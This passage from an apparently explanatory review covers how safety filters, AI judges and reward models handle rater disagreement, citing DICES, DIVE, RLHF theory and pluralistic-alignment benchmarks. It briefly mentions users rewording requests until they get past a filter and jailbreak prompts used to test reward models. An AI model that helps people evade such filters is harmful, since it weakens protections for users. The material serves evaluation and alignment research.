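*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known data on this. It contains conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States. The other part, DICES-350, has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 people in the United States. The researchers excluded 19 of these raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings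 per conversation.

About 60% of these ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The raters answered 16 questions on topics such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". This rule could inflate the share of objectors. If raters ticked "yes" by accident on 1% of questions, they would rate 15% of harmless conversations "unsafe", and these errors alone would exceed a threshold of 0.091.

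Latine raters agreed with one another most on a measure of inter-rater reliability, but white raters agreed most on two measures of how far votes concentrated on one answer. Aroyo and colleagues also found that some demographic characteristics mattered more than others. Only four of eleven AI judges passed the AltRA-Test on the conversations these raters judged.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, extended the approach to images. Their dataset, DIVE, has 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image a model generated from it, covering bias, sexually explicit content and violence. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. The raters scored each image from 1 to 5 for harm to themselves and for harm to others. Overall agreement was only 0.24.

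The average differences between groups were modest. If we picked a woman and a man at random, there would be a 55% chance that the woman gave the higher score for harm to herself, where 50% would mean no difference. The chance was 57% for a Black rater compared with a white rater, and 50.3% for the youngest age band compared with the oldest. All the differences were smaller when people judged harm to others.

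Grouping raters by a combination of characteristics revealed more differences. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everybody else. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole, but almost 1.4 for the youngest Black raters and 1.3 for Black millennials. A filter tuned to any single characteristic would miss some of these differences.

To see how this affects decisions, the researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and looked for images that the group would flag and the others would pass. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 such images in the bias category, about 6% of its 450 images. Part of this may be chance. Each image has about 32 ratings, with only six or so from each ethnic group, and drawing five of the same six a hundred times can't show whether six other people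 from that group would have agreed. But white raters showed a weaker trend in the opposite direction, passing 17 bias images that the others flagged, and chance alone doesn't obviously explain that reversal.

Disagreement of this kind supports looking at groups separately, but a threshold for each group needs far more ratings than most teams collect. If 10% of every group finds a reply unacceptable, the reply should pass a threshold of 0.167. DICES-350 has five racial groups of 13 to 25 members each, and at least one of them would exceed that threshold by chance 56% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the whole panel of 104. In DIVE, each of the 30 combined groups contributes about one rating per image, so a threshold for each group would let one person veto an image.

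An AI judge could fill the gap if it could predict each group's share. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small Gemma model. Telling it which group to represent raised the average rank correlation with that group's scores from 0.02 to 0.23, still far too low to set a threshold by. Larger models may do better.

A developer can also keep one threshold for everyone and penalize some misses more than others. For the third reply in the table, suppose the penalty for a miss is 15 for objectors in the small group and 5 for other objectors. The expected penalty is then 1.29 for passing the reply and 0.90 for blocking it, so the filter blocks it. The developer has to say openly how much worse the harm is for that group, and other people can dispute the figure. This method is less sensitive to one stray rating than a separate threshold for each group, but the developer still needs a figure for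 the group's share.

### Should a written policy replace the poll?

Some would argue that a written policy, rather than a panel, should define harm, because safety isn't a matter of taste. Raters may not know that a set of instructions is dangerous, and a policy can protect a small group even if nobody on the panel belongs to it.

DICES shows that the choice of target matters. A trust and safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. If the experts are right, a majority vote misses many unsafe conversations. Blocking conversations that a smaller share of the crowd calls unsafe would catch some of these, but it would also block more of those that the experts consider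 safe.

Policy reviewers are sometimes the more lenient side, however. Five raters trained in a safety policy labelled the images in DIVE. Their majority vote and two automatic classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, all passed the same 307 of the 450 bias images. All three missed many bias images that the diverse raters considered harmful. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Rastogi and colleagues chose images that had divided the policy raters and used the higher of each diverse rater's two harm scores. But bias often depends on cultural context that a general policy leaves out.

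The cost rule also works with a written policy, but p then means the probability that a reply breaks the policy, and a trained reviewer can in principle settle whether it does. The developer then has to validate the judge against trained reviewers instead of a cross-section of users. A judge built for one purpose may fail at the other. Yadav tested five open-weight guard models, designed to detect violations of a safety policy, on 435 Civil Comments. Their ROC AUC for the crowd's majority label ranged from 0.57, barely above chance, to 0.83. Yadav's explanation is that guard models learn to flag clear violations, and many of these comments are borderline.

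A policy seems the better authority where harm depends on facts, such as a drug dose or a working exploit, or where the law has settled the matter. For insults, stereotypes and frank advice, somebody has to decide what the policy forbids, and ratings from the people affected are relevant evidence. Even with a clear policy, the developer has to choose the confidence threshold at which the judge blocks a reply.

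### AI judges and clinicians

A medical study shows that AI judges can differ from experts in the more harmful direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message from medical conversations. A safe reply would acknowledge the missing information, ask for it, or qualify its advice. Four chatbots answered and then judged whether the replies handled the gap appropriately. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, a physician, rated 50 of the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

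The stricter clinician passed 52% of the replies and the other passed 70%. The four AI judges passed between 66% and 84%. All four were clearly more permissive than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more permissive than the other. Afrasyab found that 14 of the 33 shortened messages behind the 50 replies were flawed because they could still be answered, though the judges were more lenient on the sound items.

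Afrasyab then compared ways of combining the judges' votes. In the table, a wrong pass is a reply that the rule passed but the clinician failed, and a wrong fail is the reverse. A wrong pass counts as five times as bad as a wrong fail.

| Reply passes if | Wrong passes / wrong fails, stricter clinician | Cost | Wrong passes / wrong fails, more lenient clinician | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least two of four judges pass it | 16 / 1 | 81 | 9 / 3 | 48 |
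| at least three pass it | 12 / 3 | 63 | 7 / 7 | 42 |
| all four pass it | 8 / 3 | 43 | 5 / 9 | 34 |
| Grok 4.3 alone passes it | 9 / 2 | 47 | 5 / 7 | 32 |

Requiring all four judges to pass a reply gives each judge a veto. Measured against the stricter clinician, this rule does better than the looser voting rules even if both kinds of error are weighted equally. Measured against the more lenient clinician, it makes more errors than the two-judge rule (14 versus 12) and does better only because wrong passes count for more. A single strict judge did about as well as the four-judge veto against both clinicians, so the gain may come more from strictness than from combining several opinions.

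This exploratory part of the study compares eight rules on 50 replies. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and Afrasyab presents the result as a hypothesis for a larger study. A veto among AI judges also misses some replies that the stricter clinician would fail, since that clinician agreed with the judges on only 74% of the 31 replies that all four passed.

### When to ask a person

The filter can also refer a reply to a human reviewer. If a review costs h and settles the matter, referral is the cheapest option when

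min(p × m, (1 − p) × c) > h

Yadav's main example sets c = 1, m = 5 and h = 0.5, so comments go to review when between 10% and 50% of raters object. The example reply, at 15%, falls in this range. Its expected loss is 0.75 if passed, 0.85 if blocked and 0.5 if reviewed. A reply that splits its raters 50/50 gains nothing from review, because blocking it also has an expected loss of 0.5. Review reduces the loss most at the threshold of 16.7%, so the most contested replies are not the ones that benefit most from it.

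Yadav's experiment confirms that the two groups of items differ. Referring the comments whose recalibrated probability was closest to 50% led to a slightly higher average cost than referring comments at random (0.554 against 0.546). Referring those closest to the cost-based threshold lowered the average to 0.504, and a perfect choice of comments would have lowered it to 0.417. Using the model's raw confidence worked equally well, but only because a raw probability of 0.5 happened to correspond to about 24% of raters, which is near the threshold. That coincidence could disappear with other costs or a recalibrated model.

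Platforms may want people to review contested comments for other reasons, such as recognising satire or reclaimed slurs. To find such comments, Yadav asked the model separate questions about threats, insults and other kinds of toxicity, and measured how undecided its answers were. This measure detected the comments that most divided raters with a ROC AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.46 for the model's raw confidence. But it was almost useless for reducing costs, and it did not work as well on a hate speech dataset, where its ROC AUC was 0.52.

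### What a guarantee of agreement covers

Other researchers let the judge abstain when it is unsure, and guarantee how often the remaining verdicts will agree with people. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), the developer chooses a target, such as 85% agreement. Using a calibration set with human labels, the method starts with a very strict confidence cut-off and lowers it step by step, as long as a statistical upper bound on disagreement stays below 15%. To measure confidence, it shows the model examples of several annotators' preferences and checks how much the resulting verdicts agree with one another.

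If a cheap model isn't confident enough, the method tries a stronger one, and it abstains if the strongest is also unsure. On comparisons of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, the models gave a verdict on 63% of items and met the 85% target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to judge every item.

In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) show a single judge each pair of answers in both orders. They average its two preferences and accept the verdict only if the average is far enough from an even split. For a maximum error rate of 10%, the accepted verdicts in the calibration set must include at least nine correct ones for every error, plus ten more. The observed error rates were just under 10% on all three main benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the judges accepted between 25% and 54% of the comparisons.

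Jung and colleagues' target holds for at least 90% of the calibration sets a developer might draw, while the limit in SCOPE holds only on average over such sets. Both guarantees are for agreement with a single human label. Jung and colleagues use the majority's verdict when an item has several ratings, but Chatbot Arena has only one rating per item, so there the label is one person's preference. SCOPE also treats one human label as the truth, after removing ties. Both papers test comparisons between two answers, and SCOPE leaves the rating of single items, which a filter needs, to future work.

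A high rate of agreement is weak assurance that a filter is safe, because it counts misses and wrong blocks equally. When harmful replies are rare, a filter that passes everything can reach that rate. A guarantee of agreement with the majority also wouldn't protect the 15% who find the example reply unacceptable. Most raters don't call it unacceptable, so a judge that confidently passes it counts as correct, even if a miss does ten times as much harm as a wrong block. A developer would need a guarantee on the rate of misses or on the total harm from both kinds of error, and neither paper tests one.

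Both guarantees also assume that new items resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues' method still worked when they calibrated it on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others. Users who keep rewording a request until it gets past a filter would be a harder test.

Abstaining does help find difficult items. When Jung and colleagues collected extra ratings, an average of 82% of people agreed with the majority on the items their method had left undecided, compared with 90% on the rest. But this also means a single reviewer's verdict is less likely to match other people's on the items that reviewers receive.

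Lail's method offers no guarantee, but it tries to predict the full split among raters and to refer items for which its estimate of that split is uncertain. On language inference data, its advantage over referring items by total uncertainty disappeared when the budget for human labels was small, as it normally is for a filter with heavy traffic. The method can also refer items when the uncertainty doesn't affect the filter's decision. For example, a filter with a threshold of 0.167 doesn't need human labels to determine whether 40% or 80% of people object, because it blocks the reply in either case.

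Ignorance of the true share does matter for the example reply. If the judge's prediction of 15% is about as informative as five human ratings, as Lail estimated for his data, the true share could easily be 5% or 30%. More ratings would help show which side of the threshold it is on. Once the developer knows that the share is about 15%, further ratings add little. A reviewer can still help by noticing context that the raters missed or by applying a written policy. But if the 15% object because of their values, either they or the people who wanted the reply will lose out whatever the reviewer decides. The referral formula omits this loss because it rests on the assumption that a review settles the matter, so it makes referral look better than it is for disagreements about values.

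## Which target fits a reward model?

A safety filter uses a verdict to decide what happens to one reply. When developers use verdicts to train a chatbot, a verdict on one pair of replies affects how the chatbot answers many other questions.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, or an AI judge in their place, see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model* learns from these picks to give any reply a single number, its reward. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies with high rewards. Minority views can get lost when the reward model is trained or when the chatbot is.

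### From picks to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the gap between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A gap of zero predicts an even split, and a gap of 0.405 predicts that 60% of raters pick A.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' picks as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the logarithmic score. With only two replies, the best fit reproduces the vote exactly. If 60% of raters pick A, the gap between the two rewards settles at ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405. Individual picks and a soft label of 0.60 give the same result because the average loss is the same. A majority label records only that A won, so a wider gap always improves the fit, and the gap grows until a penalty on large rewards or an early end to training stops it.

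### The labels can change the winner

With three replies, the choice of labels can change which reply gets the highest reward. Suppose 55% of raters rank the replies A, B, C from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first reply | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | A |
| A against C | 55% | A |
| B against C | 100% | B |

A wins both of its majority contests, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*, and a reward model trained on majority labels puts it first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that majority voting before the Bradley-Terry fit ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. This ranking always puts a Condorcet winner first.

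If each label comes from a randomly drawn rater, A wins 55% of its comparisons on average, B wins 72.5% (the average of 45% and 100%), and C wins 22.5%, so B now comes first. Ranking by average win rate is called the *Borda rule*.

Either reply is a defensible choice. Most raters rank A first, but 45% of all raters rank it last. Every rater ranks B first or second.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when raters compare evenly sampled pairs, Bradley-Terry fitting follows the Borda rule, which ranks replies by their average win rate. Whenever a reply's average predicted win rate is too low or too high, raising or lowering its reward improves the fit, so at the best fit the predicted rate equals the actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards rank the replies in the same order as their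 actual win rates.

Only the averages have to be right, though. In the example, the best fit predicts that 37% of raters prefer A to B, 73% prefer A to C, and 82% prefer B to C. All three shares are wrong, and the model even predicts that most raters prefer B to A.

### When the result depends on the sample

The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable reward for every reply. The ranking also depends on which replies the raters see. B comes first only if C makes up more than a tenth of the sampled replies. With nine paraphrases of A, one B and one C, A returns to first place, although no rater has changed their mind. Chatbots often produce many versions of one answer, so this could easily happen by accident. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many near-copies, but the developer has to decide how similar two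 replies must be to count as copies.

Real reward models also have to score replies that nobody has rated, so they can't adjust each reward freely. As a result, a model can rank C above B even though every rater prefers B. According to the survey, Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

Majority labels from small panels don't reliably put A first either. A majority of three random raters prefers A to B only 57% of the time. If a fresh panel of three votes on each comparison, A's average win rate is 57% and B's is 71%, so B still ranks first. A ranks first only with panels of at least 19. A developer who asks three people per pair and keeps the majority verdict may think the reward follows the majority when it follows something close to the Borda rule.

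Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 55% who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B's win rate falls to 45% and A comes first. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one rater at random and follows that rater's ranking, so A would win 55% of the time and B 45%. Paid raters probably have little reason to coordinate such a lie, but users who rate a chatbot's political answers might.

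### A 60/40 preference can become 98/2

Even if the reward model records a split correctly, the chatbot may not reproduce it. Developers call the chatbot's probabilities of giving each reply its *policy*. They train the policy π to earn high rewards without moving too far from the *reference policy* π_ref, which is the chatbot before this stage of training:

maximise E[r] − λ KL(π‖π_ref)

The weight λ determines how strongly the KL penalty holds the policy back. Suppose there are two replies, and the policy gives A with probability q and the reference policy gives it with probability q₀. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to q to zero gives

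r_A − r_B = λ [ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(q₀ / (1 − q₀))]

Rearranging this gives the odds of A under the trained policy:

q / (1 − q) = q₀ / (1 − q₀) × exp((r_A − r_B) / λ)

If 60% of raters prefer A, exp(r_A − r_B) is 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the odds of A over B are therefore 1.5 to the power 1/λ. They are 1.5 to 1 when λ is 1, and about 58 to 1 when λ is 0.1.

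| KL weight λ | Trained policy (A/B), if the reference is 50/50 | Trained policy (A/B), if the reference is 20/80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60/40 | 27/73 |
| 0.5 | 69/31 | 36/64 |
| 0.1 | 98/2 | 94/6 |
| No penalty | 100/0 | 100/0 |

The policy matches the raters only when the reference policy is even and λ is 1. A weaker penalty exaggerates the majority's preference, and an uneven reference policy adds its bias. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case *preference collapse*. They point out that without a penalty, even a 51/49 preference becomes 100/0, although the reward model has made no mistake.

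They propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, so that the chatbot's probabilities match those of the reward model. In tests on two small language models, this reduced the KL divergence between chatbot and reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 on one and from 1.16 to 0.68 on the other. But the reward model may itself misrepresent people. In the three-reply example, a policy that matched the fitted rewards perfectly would give B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%, even though 55% of raters like A best and none like C best.

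The size of the gaps between rewards matters here, as well as the order in which they rank the replies. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes that two reward functions that rank the replies identically lead to the same policies without a KL penalty, but may lead to different policies with one. Borda's theorem therefore identifies which reply gains most from training, but the policy's final probabilities also depend on the reward gaps, the penalty and the reference policy.

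A policy that answers 60/40 isn't necessarily better for users. As with a judge's verdicts, always giving A suits 60% of people, while a 60/40 mix of A and B suits only 52%. And if B contains a wrong drug dose, the chatbot shouldn't keep giving it. Sharpening then helps because it removes most of the effect of the raters' mistakes. It does harm when developers assume that a faithful reward model will preserve a minority view.

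### What a vote leaves out

A vote for A over B doesn't record how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is federal aid for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% and lose one point of benefit each when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain twenty points each. Mentioning it raises the average benefit by 3.2 points but loses the vote by 80% to 20%. Soft labels record the 20% share accurately, but not how much the information matters to those users.

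The three replies have the same problem. Suppose every rater scores them from 0 to 1.

| | Scores from the 55% | Scores from the 45% | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | A 1, B 0.9, C 0 | A 0, B 1, C 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.945 |
| Second population | A 1, B 0.1, C 0 | A 0, B 0.2, C 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.145 |

Both populations give the same rankings and the same votes, but the best reply on average is B in the first and A in the second, so no rule that uses only the votes can pick the best reply in both.

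Votes from separate raters can also fail to show which option is a compromise. If half the raters rank A over B over C and half rank C over B over A, every comparison is a 50/50 tie and B is everybody's second choice. Every comparison is also tied if half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B, but then A is everybody's second choice. Asking each rater for two comparisons on the same prompt would tell these populations apart. For example, raters who prefer A to B also prefer B to C in the first population but not in the second. Halpern and colleagues report in their survey that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population.

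### How much does the missing information cost?

Researchers measure this loss as *distortion*, the average benefit of the best possible policy divided by that of the policy actually learned. A distortion of 2 means that users get half the benefit they could have had. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out the worst case for populations with mixed preferences. They assume that each reply has a value u between 0 and 1 for each user, and that users choose with some randomness:

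P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s (u_A − u_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied to one person at a time. The number s measures how reliably people pick the reply they value more. At s = 5, a user picks that reply 99% of the time when the values are 1 and 0, and 62% of the time when the values differ by only 0.1. Under this assumption, votes contain some information about strength of preference, because people who care little about the difference choose less consistently.

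With one comparison per user, the worst-case distortion of any method is at least

(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

This bound is about 2.5 at s = 5, even with unlimited data. Nash learning from human feedback achieves it. The method uses no reward model and looks for a policy whose replies no other permitted policy would beat in a vote, on average. RLHF does worse. Its worst-case distortion is at least about s when s is large and there is no KL constraint, and it can grow exponentially in s with one.

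*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) gives a more favourable account of RLHF. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the replies raters compared and the replies the reference policy tends to produce. If the two distributions match and the developer caps the rewards, the worst-case distortion of RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible. Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so this is more a refinement than a rebuttal. It also suggests collecting preferences on replies from the model the developer is about to train, instead of reusing comparisons of other models' replies.

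These are worst cases, and the loss in practice may be much smaller. Low distortion also doesn't protect minorities. Nash learning produces only A in the three-reply example and only the majority's reply in a 60/40 split, because a Condorcet winner beats every other reply in a head-to-head majority vote.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses this by letting the policy depend on the user's groups. The method extends the Nash bound to every group at once, even when groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Both figures are well below the theoretical worst case, though four coffees are an easy test. The method requires each user's group memberships during training and afterwards, and somebody has to choose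 the groups in advance.

### Do reward models notice disagreement?

The theory concerns ideal fits, so we should also check what trained reward models do. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets of chatbot replies with several annotators per pair. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, it found that annotators disagreed about the better reply on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these disagreements, differences over length contributed to 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the replies contributed to 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from something other than careless rating, though much of it concerned style more than deep values.

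Standard reward models barely distinguished pairs of replies that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores from 1 to 5, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two replies when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite replies. Training on every annotator's label reduced the gaps overall but didn't help the models separate divided pairs from agreed ones. Bradley-Terry models had an ROC AUC between 0.44 and 0.49 on this task, slightly worse than guessing.

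Individual labels therefore preserve information that a standard reward model may not learn to use, partly because a single number per reply can't distinguish a tie from a split. A gap of zero between two replies could mean that everyone finds them equally good, or that half the raters love the first and hate the second while the other half feel the opposite.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' *distributional preference learning* gives each reply a range of possible rewards. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each reply, and the probability that a rater prefers A is

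Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A reply that some people love and others hate should get a large σ, and one that everyone finds mediocre should get a small σ. Training needs only ordinary comparisons, without the raters' names.

They tested this on a dataset in which raters judged which reply was more helpful in half the comparisons and which was less harmful in the other half. The model had no labels showing which question the raters had answered. The mean explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower share for the combined data shows that the model detected the conflict between the two criteria without those labels.

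Zhang and colleagues improved on this version by also using ties and whether each preference was slight or strong. On MultiPref, their model identified divided pairs with a ROC AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the earlier method, and it predicted annotators' choices as accurately as a standard reward model. This result is modest but useful, and suggests that even a crude record of preference strength is worth collecting.

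### One reward or several?

A developer with a range of rewards for each reply still needs a rule for deciding which reply to favour. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a cautious rule that scores each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted rewards. They applied it to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

| Reward model trained on both kinds of comparison | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
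|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, scored by the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The table uses the version of the model that spreads probability over a fixed list of rewards. The whole improvement came from the cautious rule, and predicting a distribution did not help by itself. The experiment tested only the reward models' preferences and did not train a chatbot on them. The cautious rule would be far too strict for ordinary disagreements, since a view held by 2% of raters could decide a reply's score, much like the veto that works so badly in a safety filter.

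Another option is to train several reward functions and give each a weight. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the weighted share of functions that prefer each reply should match the share of annotators who do. Two functions are enough for the three replies. One ranks A over B over C with a weight of 0.55, and the other ranks B over C over A with a weight of 0.45. Together they reproduce all three votes, which no single Bradley-Terry reward can do.

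They prove that small collections of reward functions can come close to the human shares in general, although finding a perfect match is computationally hard. In their experiments, the collections matched the shares better than any single reward function could. However, the functions need not correspond to real groups of raters, because different mixes of people can produce identical votes, as the hidden compromises show.

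### Which labels should a developer use?

If the raters differ only by mistake, majority labels are reasonable, since voting removes independent errors. They may matter less than one would expect, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that individual labels already put the replies in the right order if random errors affect all replies equally. Majority labels do change the size of the gaps between the replies' scores. For example, if 20% of raters misread a drug dose, a soft label of 0.80 with λ = 1 and an even reference policy leaves the chatbot giving the wrong dose a fifth of the time. A majority label avoids this, and a label from someone who has looked up the dose is better still.

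For disagreements over taste or values, individual labels or soft labels are the better default, because a developer can convert them to majority labels later but can't recover the minority's judgments from majority labels. A standard reward model trained on them favours broadly acceptable replies. That seems sensible for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer, as long as nobody has much more at stake than the others. When some people have much more at stake, as in the Pell Grant example, the developer needs evidence of how strong people's preferences are and an explicit rule for weighing it. A reward distribution can then be worth the extra work.

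An AI judge that supplies a reward model's labels has to meet the distribution target if those labels are meant to imitate random raters' labels. The judge that agrees most often with random raters always gives the most common verdict, so it produces majority labels. Averaging a judge's score probabilities, as Wang and colleagues did, does not necessarily meet the distribution target.

Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge that returns a single verdict picked a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref pairs where people disagreed, about as often as on pairs where they agreed (73.1%). When people disagreed over whether the chatbot should comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose the complying reply in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A reward model trained on these verdicts would learn to favour compliance where people are split.

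Changing the judge can change what the reward model learns, even if both judges see the same qualities in the replies. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 AI judges to compare 50,013 pairs of replies, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. Two judges were excluded because their answers depended heavily on the order of the replies. Among the other 19, judges who chose different winners still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home-workout plans, all 19 found the same plan more specific, but they split 11 to 8 over which was better because they gave different weights to the same qualities.

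Cao and colleagues adjusted those weights to fit a set of reference labels, which raised average agreement with them from 66.5% to 72.0%. Adjustable weights make a judge easier to adapt, but if the reference labels record only one winner per pair, the judge still learns a single set of priorities. The developer would need labels from individual raters to find out whose priorities those are.

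## Which target fits the representation of many viewpoints?

Safety filters and reward models reduce many opinions to one decision or score. Other systems, such as a chatbot that explains a contested political question or a tool that estimates how the public would react to a reply, should show the disagreement. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways for a model to do this.

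An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A *steerable* model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture or an ethical theory. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

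| Kind of pluralism | A chatbot's answer on whether adults should get frank advice about risky diets | What an AI judge has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explains all the main positions | Whether the people who hold each position would feel represented |
| Steerable | Answers as a cautious nurse would, if asked to | The verdicts of people with that perspective |
| Distributional | Supports frank advice in 60% of runs, if 60% of people do | The share of people behind each verdict |

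The majority and random-rater targets fit none of the three kinds of pluralism, because a judge does best on both by always giving the most common verdict. Distributional pluralism requires the distribution target. Steerable pluralism usually does too, because members of a group such as nurses also disagree, and the judge has to reproduce the spread of their verdicts. Overton pluralism is closer to the range target but more demanding, because the reply has to cover the whole range instead of just falling within it.

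All three have drawbacks. Overton pluralism can create false balance by giving a poorly supported claim as much room as a well-supported one. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Somebody has to decide which perspectives a steerable model may adopt.

Ordinary chatbot training may also reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after this training, and the models' answers were almost always further from people's afterward. For Gemma 7B, the Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) from Americans' survey answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52. These were small models from 2024 or earlier, but developers usually build AI judges on models with similar training.

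### Do people feel represented?

The most direct test of Overton pluralism is to ask people whether a reply represents their view. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each three of 60 questions on subjects such as gun control, religion and family. Participants wrote down their own view, rated how well eight models' replies represented it on a scale from 1 to 5, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people with similar voting patterns and treated each group as a viewpoint. A reply counts as covering a viewpoint if that group gives it an average rating of at least 4.

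Participants held six viewpoints on gun control. A reply that covers only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) scores 2/6, or 0.33, if all viewpoints count equally, and 0.66 if each counts in proportion to its supporters.

The models' average coverage was 0.39, or 0.48 with proportional weights. Satisfying only the largest group on every question would give a weighted score of 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. The models therefore often failed to satisfy even the largest group. This may be because people who share a view can still disagree about whether a reply represents it. The study tested models from early 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer ones may score higher.

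Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested an AI judge as a substitute for the participants on the 15 most political questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a participant's written view and their ratings of seven replies, and predicted their rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the average of the participant's other seven ratings as the prediction was off by 0.70, so the judge was only slightly more accurate.

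The paper's headline result for the judge is a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. However, the researchers replaced the human ratings of one model at a time, so seven of the eight models kept their human scores in every comparison. Ranking all eight by the judge's predictions gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Much of the difference comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and the judge ranked first. Without it, the correlation is 0.68. Eight models with similar scores provide limited evidence, but a developer should be wary of using this judge to rank models, even for the early screening that the researchers suggest.

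A high coverage score can also be misleading. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, point out that a reply can raise its coverage by listing more views, including views nobody holds. They therefore pair coverage with *validity*, the share of the reply's views that people support, whereas Poole-Dayan and colleagues measure coverage alone. If people hold five views and a reply presents ten, including four of the five, its coverage is 0.8 but its validity is 0.4.

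Few other benchmarks ask people directly. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) combine arguments from the debate site Kialo with Reddit discussions, and describe the cost of human validation as a constraint on earlier work. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares the perspectives in reviews written by people and by models. Comparing a model's output with existing texts can show that a view is missing, but not whether the people who hold it would feel represented by a reply that mentions it. Wu and Bodhwani found only four works on Overton pluralism that met their criteria, and all four treated the population as a whole. It is therefore largely unknown whether a particular country or minority would recognise the views that models present as its own.

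### Views that go together

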